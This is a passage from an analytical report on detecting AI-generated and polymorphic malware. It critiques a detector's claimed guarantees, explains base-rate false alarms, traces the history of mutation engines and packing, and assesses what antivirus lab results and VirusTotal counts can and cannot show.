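Edward and Eslamimehr (2026) present *CogniCrypt*, a detector for AI-generated malware with what they call "provable guarantees". It uses concolic execution, which runs a program on a real input and records the condition that decided each branch. It then reverses one of these conditions and uses a solver to find an input that would send the program down the other branch. This can reach code that stays dormant in an ordinary sandbox.

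The number of possible paths through a program grows exponentially with the number of branches, so CogniCrypt has a language model score the unexplored paths and explores the most suspicious first. A separate classifier judges each path, and the search ends when the classifier flags one or has judged a fixed number. In one test on ransomware written by GPT-4, the language model ranked the malicious path third out of 847.

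Edward and Eslamimehr describe their first theorem as soundness, meaning "no false negatives under the threat model", but the theorem states that whenever CogniCrypt flags a program, some run of that program matches a behaviour on a list of malicious behaviours. This limits false positives rather than false negatives, since a detector that never flagged anything would satisfy the theorem and miss all malware. The proof also holds only "up to the classifier's error rate", so it does not rule out false positives either.

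Their second theorem does concern missed malware. It states that CogniCrypt will detect a malicious path if the path is among those it has the budget to explore. Together with the threat model, this leaves out a good deal:

- The malicious behaviour must be on the list. The examples include reading a sensitive file and later sending data, and arranging to start automatically. A harmful act that nobody listed is outside the guarantee. Backup software also reads sensitive files and sends data, so CogniCrypt could flag it without violating the first theorem.
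- The language model must rank the malicious path high enough. It placed the path in the top 5 per cent for 96.8 per cent of the malware samples. With a budget of that size, the guarantee would not apply to the rest.
- The classifier must recognise the path as malicious once CogniCrypt reaches it. This assumes the answer to much of the original problem, and the proof supports it only with a measured success rate.
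- The attacker must have no access to CogniCrypt's internal parameters or training data. However, Edward and Eslamimehr plan to publish the source code, the trained models and their set of AI-generated malware. An attacker could then study the published version, and the assumption would no longer hold for anyone using it.

The experiments are more informative than the theorems. Edward and Eslamimehr had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 write 2,500 malicious programs, and CogniCrypt detected 96.8 per cent of them, missing about 80. The test was designed around CogniCrypt's own threat model, and the models that wrote the samples are now several generations old.

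The false positive rate is less clear. Edward and Eslamimehr report that 98.2 per cent of the flagged files were malicious. Measuring this requires harmless files, but their description of the test set lists none. Their figures fit a test in which half the files were harmless and CogniCrypt wrongly flagged about 1.8 per cent of those. On a real computer, far fewer than half of all files are malicious, so with the same error rates, a smaller share of the flagged files would be malicious.

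### Why rare malware makes most alarms false

Suppose a company scans a million files and one in 10,000 is malicious. Its detector catches 99 per cent of malware and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless files. It therefore catches 99 of the 100 malicious files and flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 9 per cent of its roughly 1,099 alarms are correct.

As with Gemini's false alarms in the first section, the cause is that harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy, where the base rate is the share of files that are malicious. Axelsson (2000) applied the point to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and argued that the false alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness.

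By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are correct is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. When p is very small, this share depends heavily on f. In the following figures, d stays at 99 per cent and only f changes.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
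| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

Raising the detection rate has almost no effect on this share. If a detector caught all 100 malicious files and still flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless ones, 9.1 per cent of its alarms would be correct. At the false positive rate inferred for CogniCrypt, the company would receive nearly 18,000 false alarms and 97 true ones.

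Most detectors produce a score, and the vendor sets the threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts false positives from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent but lowers detection from 99 to 90 per cent. The company's analysts then have 190 alarms to investigate instead of 1,099, but the detector misses ten malicious files instead of one. The better setting depends on how long a false alarm takes to investigate and how much damage a missed file can do.

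Axelsson's example assumed a network of a few dozen computers that produced a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies in power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false.

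A second check can remove most false alarms. If the company passed its 1,099 flagged files to another detector with the same error rates, and the two detectors made mistakes independently, about 98 true alarms and one false alarm would remain. In practice the mistakes are not independent, because a harmless program that looks suspicious to one detector often looks suspicious to another. Layered defences still reduce false alarms, especially when the layers use different kinds of evidence.

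The base rate can also change. If language models helped attackers produce ten times as much malware, one file in 1,000 would be malicious. The same detector would raise 990 true alarms and about 999 false ones, so about half its alarms would now be right. The company would still be less safe, because the detector would miss ten malicious files instead of one.

### Approving programs and restricting permissions

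A defender can avoid much of this difficulty by allowlisting, which means letting a computer run only approved programs. The computer can check that a file's hash is on a list of approved hashes, or that a trusted publisher has signed the file. Both checks are fast, and neither requires predicting what the program will do. Rewriting malware does not get it past a list of hashes, because the new version's hash is not on the list either.

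Windows, by contrast, has traditionally let people run a wide range of unsigned software, and still does, according to Windows Latest's *Windows to allow only signed apps and drivers to run by default* (2026). In February 2026 Microsoft announced that it would move towards allowing only properly signed apps, services and drivers by default. According to Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026), the company will introduce the change gradually so that existing software keeps working, and users and administrators will be able to make exceptions for particular apps.

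The change is slow even in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the case for it is strongest because malicious code can interfere with almost everything else. According to Microsoft's *Expanding memory integrity protection across Windows devices* (2026), updates began in October 2026 to turn on a rule that admits only trusted kernel code and drivers on more PCs, but only after checking each machine's compatibility and performance. Microsoft is also testing Windows baseline protection, which checks a PC's protections and is separate from the plan to run only signed apps. Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) describes it as giving a PC a "verifiable security state". TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) reports that Microsoft does not plan a wider release of the feature until 2027.

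Allowlisting makes ordinary work harder. Every update changes a program's hash, so someone has to approve the new version or trust its publisher in advance. A developer who compiles a program twenty times a day creates twenty unapproved files. Spinellis observed that preventive measures tend to interfere with installing and repairing software, and that many people manage their own computers with full administrator rights and little training. If a user like the clerk can make an exception for any program, an attacker only has to persuade the clerk to allow the fake invoice viewer.

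Approval also does not guarantee that a program is safe. A signature identifies the publisher, but malicious programs can be signed, as was the recipe finder that Unit 42 described. Approved programs can also run code that nobody approved. An interpreter, for example, runs any script it receives, including one that a language model wrote a second earlier. Spinellis pointed out that attackers can also exploit a flaw in a program by hiding instructions in a document or music file, which the program then runs. A list of approved programs therefore has to be combined with rules about scripts and quick repair of such flaws.

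The other method is to let unknown programs run but restrict what they can do. The redirection in Evans's proof, which discards everything a program writes, is an extreme version. It prevents every infection, but it also prevents the user from saving any work. Evans suggests that a more selective system could allow some kinds of change and block others.

Phones already work somewhat like this, and Microsoft plans to make Windows ask the user when an app tries to reach files, the camera or the microphone, or to install other software. If the fake invoice viewer has no permission to read the browser's saved passwords, it cannot steal them from there, whether a person or a language model wrote the viewer. Choosing the permissions is difficult. A password manager also needs permission to read saved passwords, and a clerk asked whether an invoice viewer may open files has good reason to say yes.

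## Records of polymorphic malware before language models

Allowlists and restricted permissions work whatever a program's code looks like, but for most of the history of personal computers, defenders relied mainly on scanners. Virus writers tried to evade the scanners by changing their viruses' code, and they had been doing this for about thirty years before language models could help them. Records from those years show how much malware already varied and what defenders had to do to keep up.

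### Mutation engines and emulators

The first file viruses copied themselves exactly, so one signature could find every copy of a virus. The main difficulty was speed. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, explains that searching whole programs for hundreds of signatures took too long on the computers of the time, so developers made scanners read only the parts of a file where viruses usually attached themselves.

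Scanners detected encrypted viruses by their decryption routines, which were often so short that a signature could match a harmless program. Developers therefore made scanners then try to decrypt the suspected virus and confirm what was inside.

According to Beaucamps's *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses*, Mark Washburn wrote the first family of polymorphic viruses in 1990, and fixed signatures no longer worked against it. In the early 1990s someone using the name Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, which other virus writers could build into their own viruses instead of working out the method themselves. In November 1993 the trade journal Virus Bulletin (1993) started a series on how polymorphic viruses worked and how to detect them.

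Ször and Ferrie, in *Hunting For Metamorphic* (2001), recall early tests in which most scanners missed some of the files infected by viruses using Dark Avenger's engine, occasionally as many as 10 per cent. When the owner replaces the detected files with clean backups, the virus infects them again from the files that the scanner missed. Each round increases the share of infected files that the scanner cannot recognise, until every file on the machine may be infected without the scanner detecting any of them.

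These engines changed code in ways that kept it working, whereas random changes would usually have made the program crash. Nachenberg writes that the more complex engines could produce "billions of billions of billions" of decryption routines that all did the same job.

At first, antivirus companies wrote a separate detection program for each difficult virus. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996) reports that each program took days or months of work. These programs also slowed the scanner and raised false alarms, because some of the routines the viruses generated looked much like legitimate code.

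Emulation let scanners use ordinary signatures again and, by Nachenberg's estimate, reduced the work to minutes or hours per virus. But the scanner now had to run every file for a while, and nearly all files were harmless. Emulating each program for five minutes would have caught almost every polymorphic virus, but no customer would have put up with the wait. Stopping after the first 15 instructions would have been fast, but a virus could evade this check by starting with instructions that did nothing.

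In 2001, Ször and Ferrie reported that most people in the field considered polymorphic viruses "boring" because most products handled them fairly easily. They added that some scanners had not survived the period.

### Metamorphic viruses around 2000

Metamorphic viruses have no constant body that emulation could expose. A few existed for DOS, Microsoft's older operating system, but they caused little trouble. The move to 32-bit Windows then set virus writers back by years. According to Ször and Ferrie, polymorphic DOS viruses reached their greatest complexity in 1996, after which writers had to learn how to infect the new system.

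Metamorphic viruses for Windows followed between 1998 and 2000. Regswap, from December 1998, kept the same instructions in every copy but changed which processor registers (small internal storage slots) they used. Ghost, discovered in May 2000, could arrange its ten subroutines in any order, giving 3,628,800 possible versions. This number was a poor guide to how hard Ghost was to detect, because the code inside the subroutines did not change and a scanner could still find it with a search pattern.

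Zperm, which appeared in June 2000, was a more serious problem because it broke up its code differently in each copy and never rebuilt a constant version. A scanner therefore could not find it with a search pattern in either the file or memory. Its engine was available to other writers, and by October two of them had used it in a new virus, Bistro.

Apparition, another early Windows virus, carried its own source code. If it found a compiler on the victim's machine, it added or removed meaningless instructions and compiled a new version of itself. Ször and Ferrie considered it fortunate that Apparition never became a major problem.

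To detect viruses like Zperm, analysts had to study the engine closely and write an algorithm that recognised its output. Some scanners could not accept a new algorithm as an ordinary database update, so their customers might wait weeks or months for a new version of the product.

Researchers also tried matching behaviour instead of code. Christodorescu's team tested its template-matching tool on variants of three email worms. Selçuk and colleagues report that it recognised all 14 variants of Netsky and Bagle but none of the seven variants of Sober, because the prototype could not handle the way Sober called a Visual Basic library. Some products already blocked suspicious behaviour on the user's machine, but Ször and Ferrie write that these products never became as popular as scanners and still needed much more development on Windows.

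Ször and Ferrie expected metamorphic worms to cause major problems on company networks. Later records show little sign of such problems. In *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (2017), Li, Roundy and colleagues found that much of the variation in malware was superficial and came from packing tools that attackers applied to finished programs. They report that the more elaborate schemes either were not widely used or were used mostly by one side, malicious or legitimate, which made them easier to interpret.

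### Packing, server-side variation and reputation

A virus that rewrites itself has to carry the engine that does the rewriting, so a defender who catches a copy can study the engine. If malware does not copy itself, its distributor can keep the engine on a server and alter the file before each download. Each victim can then receive a unique program, and defenders see only the files the engine produces.

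Li and colleagues note that many packing tools were inexpensive or free, and that attackers often used them mainly to hinder analysis, with different-looking files as a welcome by-product.

The best evidence here on how common packing was comes from *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018), which examined everything one security company received from its outside sources on 18 November 2015. Of 172,612 Windows programs, 89,557 (just over half) contained a section with entropy above 7. Entropy measures how random the bytes look, on a scale from 0 to 8, and a high value is a common sign of packing. However, an installer full of compressed files can also score highly, and some of the programs were harmless.

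Defenders responded with automatic unpacking tools. One, PolyUnpack, compared the code running in memory with the code in the original file. Selçuk and colleagues report that it identified many packed programs missed by a popular tool that relied on signatures of known packers.

Reputation systems classify a file by the machines it appears on and the other files found with it, rather than by its contents. *Guilt by Association* describes one such system, Aesop, which drew on records of 10.1 billion files from 119 million machines. Few companies can collect data on that scale. The method also needs several sightings of a file before it is much use, and Li and colleagues point out that most malware files are seen only once.

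Vendors therefore began checking unfamiliar files on their own servers before letting them run. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) describes a case from April 2017 in which a user downloaded ransomware disguised as a font. The scanner on the PC did not recognise the file but flagged it as suspicious, so it held the file and queried Microsoft's servers. The servers requested a copy, classified it as malicious with a machine-learning model and sent back a new signature. The process took about eight seconds.

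This protected even the first victim, but users had to accept a delay and let Microsoft upload their files. By default, Windows held a suspicious file for up to 10 seconds and then let it run if no verdict had arrived.

### How many files were unique

Microsoft and Li et al. measured how many malware files appeared on only one computer. Jonas, Herley et al. (2011) had done the same earlier for files of all kinds, using reports from people who ran a Windows upgrade tool.

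| Source | Sample | Share that appeared on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas and colleagues, 2011 | All files reported by 20.7 million machines over 13 months | Over 50% |
| Li and colleagues, data for 2012 | Known malware files on Norton users' machines | 75% |
| Li and colleagues, data for 2015 | Known malware files on Norton users' machines | 86% |
| Microsoft, 2017 | Malware files that Windows Defender blocked | About 96% |

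The samples differ, so the table does not show a precise trend, and the malware figures leave out anything the two companies failed to recognise. Still, unique files were clearly the norm by 2017. Most malware already had a new hash in every copy, or matched no existing signature, years before language models could write it, so finding these traits in AI-generated malware is not, on its own, evidence of a new problem.

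Finding a file on only one machine is poor evidence that it is malicious. Of all program files on Norton users' machines, harmless ones included, 81 per cent appeared on a single machine in 2012 and about 89 per cent in 2015. Malware files were slightly less likely to be unique than program files in general. Li and colleagues found 80 harmless one-machine files for every malicious one. Microsoft's .NET framework produced the largest number of these harmless files, because it compiles programs separately for each computer. Others were unique because they contained a serial number or came from an incomplete download.

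The share of malware files that are unique also differs from the share of infections they cause. If 96 files each reach one computer and four others each reach 100, then 96 per cent of the files are unique, but they cause only 96 of the 496 infections, or 19 per cent. Li and colleagues likewise found that unique files made up a smaller share of detections than of files.

### Why millions of files can come from few families

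In November 1996, Nachenberg counted more than 10,000 DOS viruses. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues cite antivirus companies' reports of fewer than a million unique malicious programs in 2008 and over a billion in 2014. Nachenberg's figure is hard to compare with the later ones because he counted viruses that people had written, while the later reports count files with different hashes, so two files that differ by one bit count as two. The thousandfold rise between 2008 and 2014 came well before attackers had language models. The volume of new malware was therefore already enormous before Microsoft reported 4.5 million new files a day for 2025.

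Such counts can include many files other than Windows programs. The company whose feed Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues studied received 1,261,882 files in one day that it had never seen before. More than 260,000 of them were firmware, probably because VirusTotal had just launched a firmware analysis service and asked vendors to submit firmware. The Windows programs the researchers analysed made up less than 14 per cent of the total.

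The researchers used the names that antivirus engines gave the files to assign 69 per cent of these programs to 1,057 families, or groups of related malware. The ten largest families contained 77 per cent of the programs assigned to a family. Two of them, Allaple and Virut, made up 70,425 files, about 41 per cent of all the Windows programs. The researchers describe both as more than ten years old.

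Allaple is a polymorphic worm that puts several different copies of itself on each machine it infects. If it infected 10,000 machines and left five copies on each, it could add 50,000 new hashes without anyone writing new code. Virut infects harmless programs, turning each one into a new malicious file.

Li and colleagues studied 800 malware families found on Norton users' machines. They found that 31 per cent of the families, about 250, spread only as unique files. Those families produced over 80 per cent of the unique malware files.

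Sorting such a feed takes a lot of machine time and labour, even when most of it is familiar. Running every Windows program for up to five minutes would occupy about 600 machines for a day. Automated steps removed 85 per cent of the programs, leaving about 26,000 for people to check. From a trial with six analysts, the researchers estimated that even a brief look at these would take more than 100 eight-hour days, and that roughly two-thirds would be harmless. These figures come from a single busy day at one company, and the mix of files changes from day to day. But any company that receives files in this way has to analyse many that are harmless, broken or already well known.

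### Can anyone model polymorphic code?

The Mutation Engine also inspired tools for disguising shellcode, the short piece of code that an attacker injects into a running program through a flaw. In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007), Song, Locasto and colleagues asked whether a defender with unlimited samples could write signatures or build a statistical model that covered all such code. They concentrated on the decoder, the 30- to 50-byte routine that decrypts the rest. It has to run as it stands, so an attacker cannot simply encrypt it too.

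In one study, researchers had six existing polymorphic engines disguise the same piece of shellcode 10,000 times each. They scored each engine on how widely its decoders varied and how much they differed from one another, with random bytes scoring 1. The scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.91. Some engines left the same bytes in the same place every time, and one put an identical nine-byte sequence in every decoder. A defender could use these traces as signatures, but they differed from engine to engine, so a signature for one would not catch the others.

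In the second experiment, the researchers looked beyond existing engines. There are 2^80 possible ten-byte sequences, far too many to test, so they used a search program that repeatedly altered and recombined the most promising ones. An emulator ran each candidate and checked whether it modified memory close to itself, as a decoder does. After several weeks the search had found about two million different sequences that did, with no sign of running out. Their bytes looked nearly random. Song and colleagues concluded that nobody could model the whole class, and that defenders would do better to model normal traffic and examine whatever did not fit.

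The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the first half of that conclusion is right. Two million ten-byte sequences are a tiny fraction of those possible. The researchers wrote that such code "saturates" the space, but their main evidence was that the sequences contained a very wide range of three-byte combinations. Only about 16.8 million such combinations exist, and the two million sequences can contain up to 16 million of them. The test also accepted code much simpler than a working decoder, as the researchers acknowledged.

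A more important limit is that they modelled what the code looked like. The dissertation *Generic Detection of Code Injection Attacks* describes Nemu, a system that runs suspicious network data in an emulator and looks for shellcode behaviour such as self-decryption, which decoders have in common even when they share no bytes. Nemu needs no signature for the particular attack, and it covers polymorphic and metamorphic shellcode.

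Modelling normal content may suit a server that receives similar traffic every day, but it is harder to apply to programs on personal computers, where most harmless files are also unique.

### The work of redesigning an engine

Counts of unique files show how much an engine produces but not how often somebody had to build a new one, and the record on new engines favours defenders more. Ször and Ferrie estimated that a virus writer needed weeks or months to create a new polymorphic virus, which often had too many bugs to spread, while a researcher might need between a few minutes and a few days to detect it. The estimate is rough, and both worked for an antivirus company, but their explanation that virus writers had surprisingly few good engines to use is plausible.

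Virus writers shared engines. In a post on a study of malware source code, 0xjet (2021) reports that the viruses Antares and Vampiro used the same polymorphic engine, and that two others shared a packing engine. Analysts who understood a shared engine could apply that knowledge to the next virus built with it.

Li and colleagues trained a classifier on file names, file structure and similar features, without unpacking the files. Among files found on only one machine, it caught 92 per cent of the malicious ones, partly because packing tools had left recognisable traces in them. It also wrongly flagged 1.4 per cent of the harmless ones. With 80 harmless files for every malicious one, those rates would produce more false alarms than correct detections if the classifier were applied to all such files.

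An attacker could remove such traces, but finding and removing them took human work. Song and colleagues thought the engine with the nine-byte sequence would be easy to fix and expected a later version to do so. Virus Bulletin (2004) noted more generally that once antivirus software has countered a set of tricks, the virus writer has to invent new ones. Defenders had to redesign their products too, as the history of emulation shows, but one improvement to a scanner could work against many viruses.

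An old engine that nobody redesigns can keep producing new files for years without giving defenders much trouble. In the 2015 feed, the sandbox's rules identified another 4,098 copies of Allaple among programs that had never been submitted to VirusTotal. Language models could make defenders' work harder, even if the number of new files per day stayed the same, by letting attackers replace a detected engine in hours instead of weeks. Comparisons with the older record should therefore cover how long a redesign takes, how much skill it needs and how often the new version works.

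## Tests of antivirus and endpoint products

How often a new version of a malicious program works depends on the antivirus and endpoint products it encounters. Independent laboratories test these products several times a year, and in 2026 most stopped more than 99 per cent of the test malware. Researchers who alter malware before testing, or who stop products from updating, often report much lower rates. Both kinds of result can be correct, because the tests use different samples and count different things as a miss.

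### Certification by independent laboratories

AV-TEST, AV-Comparatives and SE Labs regularly test and certify security products for Windows. The labs install current versions, let the products download updates and contact their vendors' servers, and then expose them to malware. They also test the products with harmless software to count false alarms.

AV-TEST uses two sets of malware: new attacks that arrive through websites and email, and widespread malware discovered in the previous four weeks. In its *Product Review and Certification Report* (2026), 16 home products tested in May and June 2026 stopped an average of 99.9 per cent of 224 new samples and, after rounding, 100 per cent of 11,772 recent ones. Results varied more in the previous round. *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (Selinger, 2026) reports that eight of 14 products missed nothing, while the weakest scored as low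 as 91.7 per cent in part of the test.

In AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), 20 home products first scanned 10,000 malicious files with and without an internet connection. The testers then ran every file that a product had not detected. They counted a miss if the product did not prevent or reverse all of the malware's changes within a set time.

SE Labs runs complete attacks that start with an email or a website and, if the product doesn't stop them, go on to steal documents and take control of the machine. Each product faces 75 general attacks, which use public malware found live on the internet that day, and 25 targeted attacks, in which testers use freely available hacking tools. The *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (2026) covers 11 products, and the *Security Evaluation Test Report Enterprise Endpoint Security* (2026) covers six products for businesses.

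| Test | Products | Malware stopped | Harmless software wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-TEST, May–June 2026 | 16 for homes | Average of 99.9% of new samples and 100% of recent ones | Average of 2 in 1.2 million files |
| AV-Comparatives, March 2026 | 20 for homes | 99.09% to 99.98% | 2 to 54 false alarms per product |
| SE Labs, April–June 2026 | 11 for homes | 90 to 100 of 100 attacks | None by eight products, a few by the other three |
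| SE Labs, April–June 2026 | 6 for businesses | 98 to 100 of 100 attacks | None |

These scores are high partly because the malware was already known. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested the products in early March, so vendors had about four weeks to add detection for any they had missed. AV-TEST's *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies* says its reference set was already in circulation, so vendors should have known it. SE Labs does not write unique malware for its tests, and so sees "no technical reason why any vendor being tested should do poorly". According to AV-Comparatives' *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test February-March 2026* (2026), a score of 100 per cent means only that a product blocked the widespread samples in that test.

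Testing with widespread malware is a sensible way to measure how well a product protects most people, but it is less informative about how well the product protects against a file that an attacker has just rewritten to target one company.

The requirements for a certificate also vary. AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) requires at least 90 per cent in the malware test and no false alarms on common business software. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026) raised its threshold from 99 to 99.6 per cent in January. SE Labs gave its second-highest award to a home product that failed to stop ten of the 25 targeted attacks, because 680 of the 1,080 available points are for handling harmless software correctly.

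AMTSO, an industry body that sets standards for such tests, checks whether laboratories follow its procedures. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q3 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) confirms that a newer SE Labs round, published on 12 November, followed those procedures. One vendor nevertheless complained that SE Labs had neither told it about the test nor let it dispute the findings. Following the procedures does not make the samples representative of the attacks a particular company will face.

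### Counting false positives

False positive results depend on which harmless files the testers choose. One vendor's home product raised 54 false alarms in AV-Comparatives' test and none in SE Labs' test. SE Labs gives more weight to false alarms on popular programs and websites, whereas AV-Comparatives counts false alarms on any clean file and expects most of these alarms to involve files with at most several hundred users. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) points out that nobody has a complete collection of legitimate files, so no test can establish how many false alarms a product raises overall.

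AV-TEST's average of two false detections in 1.2 million files is far below the 0.03 per cent that Saul and colleagues reported for Trident. But vendors can easily approve well-known programs by keeping lists of them. Most of the harmless files that Li and colleagues found on real computers appeared on only one machine, so vendors cannot list them in advance.

The two products that stopped the most malware in AV-Comparatives' March test, at 99.98 per cent, missed the top award because each raised 19 false alarms.

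### How one product can get two very different scores

The AV-Comparatives test shows how much a product's measured performance depends on which stages are counted. One product detected 56.1 per cent of the malicious files when it scanned them offline and 88.2 per cent when it could contact its vendor's servers. The testers then ran the files that the online scan had missed, about 1,180 of the 10,000, and the product stopped about 1,100 of them, which raised its protection rate to 99.17 per cent. Judged by the offline scan alone, it would have appeared to miss nearly half of all malware.

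This was also the product with 54 false alarms, so some of its protection may come from blocking anything unfamiliar. But the other products showed the same pattern to a smaller degree. The average rose from 91.2 per cent offline to 96.8 per cent online, and to 99.79 per cent after the testers ran the files.

A South Korean test produced a much lower figure because it counted detections earlier, at the moment of download. KAIST CSRC's *Is Antivirus Software Actually Getting Better* (2026) describes nine computers, each with a different antivirus product, that automatically downloaded and ran malware. The products detected around 50 per cent of it at that point in 2024, and noticeably more in 2025. These figures are closer to a scan result than to a protection rate.

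Targeted attacks also succeeded more often than general ones. Across the 11 home products, 9.5 per cent of targeted attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3 per cent of general attacks. The SE Labs product that failed to stop ten targeted attacks had stopped all 75 general ones. In half of the successful targeted attacks, the product did not detect the attacker getting in. In some others, it blocked one malicious process while the attack continued through another. SE Labs explains that many current attacks consist of steps that look reasonable on their own, such as installing a legitimate remote-management tool, and that a product that blocked every such step would make normal work impossible. The testers used well-established techniques and public tools, so an attacker does not always need new code to get past a product.

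Chance can also strongly affect the results of small tests. If a product misses a share m of all attacks, and the attacks are independent, it will stop all n attacks in a test with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. With 25 attacks, a product that misses about 11 per cent of attacks still has a 5 per cent chance of stopping them all. A product that stopped all 25 could therefore plausibly miss one attack in nine over the long run. For a product that stopped all of 10,000 samples, the same calculation gives a miss rate of at most 0.03 per cent, though only for malware like that in the test.

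Two laboratories' rankings can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Only two home products stopped every targeted attack at SE Labs, and one of them tied for fifteenth place out of 20 at AV-Comparatives.

Some tests of EDR products measure only detection, not protection. For *EDR Detection Validation 2026* (2026), AV-Comparatives set the products to report attacks without blocking them, then carried out a 14-step attack and assessed which steps each product reported and how much noise came with the reports. A good result means a security team would have had useful warnings, but someone would still have had to act on them in time.

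### Malware newer than the last update

For some years, laboratories also tested how well products handled malware that their vendors could not have seen. Virus Bulletin added such a test to its regular reviews in 2009. *VB RAP testing* (Hawes, 2009) explains that the test measured both how well products kept up with the large volume of new malware and how well they detected malware proactively.

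AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* tested products last updated on 7 March 2014 against 1,200 malicious files that had first appeared shortly after that date. A product could recognise these files only by their resemblance to older malware or by their behaviour.

Detection rates depended on how new the malware was. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* used samples from about one day after the products' last update, and detection rates were higher than in earlier tests, which had covered a longer period. The laboratory attributed the increase partly to the shorter period and partly to its use of only one sample per variant.

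AV-Comparatives (2010) told readers not to be afraid of low percentages in these tests, since a product that kept updating would detect more. The 2010 test covered only scanning, so products got no credit for malware they would have stopped when it ran. AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* lists no test of this type after 2015.

Testing a frozen product is a fair model of the moment when rewritten malware reaches its first victim, but it underestimates protection in the hours that follow, when the vendor can analyse the new file and send out an update. Freezing the product also cuts it off from help it would normally have at that first moment, such as the server check that took Microsoft about eight seconds in 2017. The offline scans in AV-Comparatives' 2026 test can't substitute for a frozen-product test, because those products had received a month of updates after the last sample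 was collected. A better way to judge a defence against malware that attackers keep rebuilding would be to test the same product repeatedly over the first minutes, hours and days of each new version.

### Tests with altered malware

Academic researchers have often tested detectors by changing the appearance of known malware and checking whether the detectors still recognised it. In *Testing Malware Detectors*, an older study that helped set this pattern, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) disguised known malware with techniques that malware writers commonly used, then ran three popular commercial scanners on it. All three did very poorly at detecting it.

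Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, showed that altered malware could also evade more advanced detectors, which examined what a program's instructions would do instead of looking for fixed patterns. They proved that their alterations could be made hard for any static analyser to undo, a result related to Spinellis's proof about mutating viruses. They concluded that static analysis alone might no longer be enough to detect malware.

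Both studies' results for particular detectors are now out of date, and neither study measured whether a complete product would have stopped the malware when it ran. Their conclusion fits the 2026 results, in which products stopped many files only after scanning had failed. The studies also measure something different from certification tests. They show that an attacker can produce versions that a detector misses, but not how often attackers do so, because the researchers made the samples themselves. The same limit applies to scores for AI-written samples, which the next section covers.

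### What a VirusTotal count can and cannot show

Reports about new malware often mention how many of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal detected it. If three of 70 engines flag a file, some of the other 67 products might still have stopped it. VirusTotal warns against using its service to compare products. The engines it runs are often command-line versions, and vendors may give them more or less aggressive settings than the products they sell. An installed product can also block the website that delivers a file, or stop the program once it starts to behave suspiciously, and the engine's verdict on VirusTotal reflects little of this.

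The AV-Comparatives figures give an idea of the difference this can make. The average product's online scans missed about 320 of the 10,000 files, but only about 21 of these went on to compromise the machine. A count based on scanning alone would have recorded all 320 as misses. (This is only an analogy, since the laboratory scanned with installed products.)

A high count can also mislead. In the same laboratory's false alarm test, 15 of the 20 products wrongly flagged some part of one harmless software package. Those 15 verdicts were not fully independent, because several products license their detection engine from another vendor, and the 15 relied on only eight main engines. AV-Comparatives also complains that vendors increasingly defend a false alarm by pointing out that other vendors flag the file on a multi-scanner service. Vendors may therefore copy a mistake that a few engines have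 already made.

In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu and colleagues (2020) recorded the daily verdicts of 65 VirusTotal engines on more than 14,000 files for a year. Verdicts changed over time, and some groups of engines were so strongly correlated that the researchers advised against treating them as independent. Requiring a minimum number of engines to agree made the overall label more stable if that number was well chosen.

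A detection count is valid only for the day of the scan, because a new file may have few detections in its first hours and many a week later, after vendors have analysed it. Vendors add detections at different speeds. AV-Comparatives' *Vendors' reaction to undetected malware samples* reports that, 100 days after the laboratory sent vendors the files their products had missed in a test, many had added detection for all of them, but six had done so for only about 90 per cent.

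VirusTotal remains useful for finding related files, checking a file's first submission date and tracking how detection spreads. A low detection count on the first day is reasonable evidence that a file does not match existing signatures, but weak evidence that it would succeed against an installed product.

Researchers also use VirusTotal to label malicious files in their own experiments, which can distort the results. If they count a file as malware only when many engines agree, they leave out malware that most engines miss, and any detector they test will look better than it is. Joyce and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for this in *EMBER2024*, a public dataset covering 3.2 million files, by including a separate set of malicious files that antivirus products initially missed.

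### Classifiers that go out of date

A machine-learning classifier can also look better than it is if researchers ignore the dates of the files. They often collect files from several years, shuffle them, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest, so some of the training files are newer than the test files. The classifier may have trained on a 2016 version of a malware family before being tested on the 2015 version, but a real product in 2015 could not have trained on the 2016 version.

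Earlier studies had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware classifiers. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) retested three classifiers under realistic conditions, using about 129,000 Android apps from a three-year period. The researchers trained the classifiers only on apps older than the test apps. They also kept malware as rare in the test set as it was among real apps, because too much malware makes a detector's alarms look more reliable. They found that the published results had been inflated and that accuracy declined as the test apps became newer.

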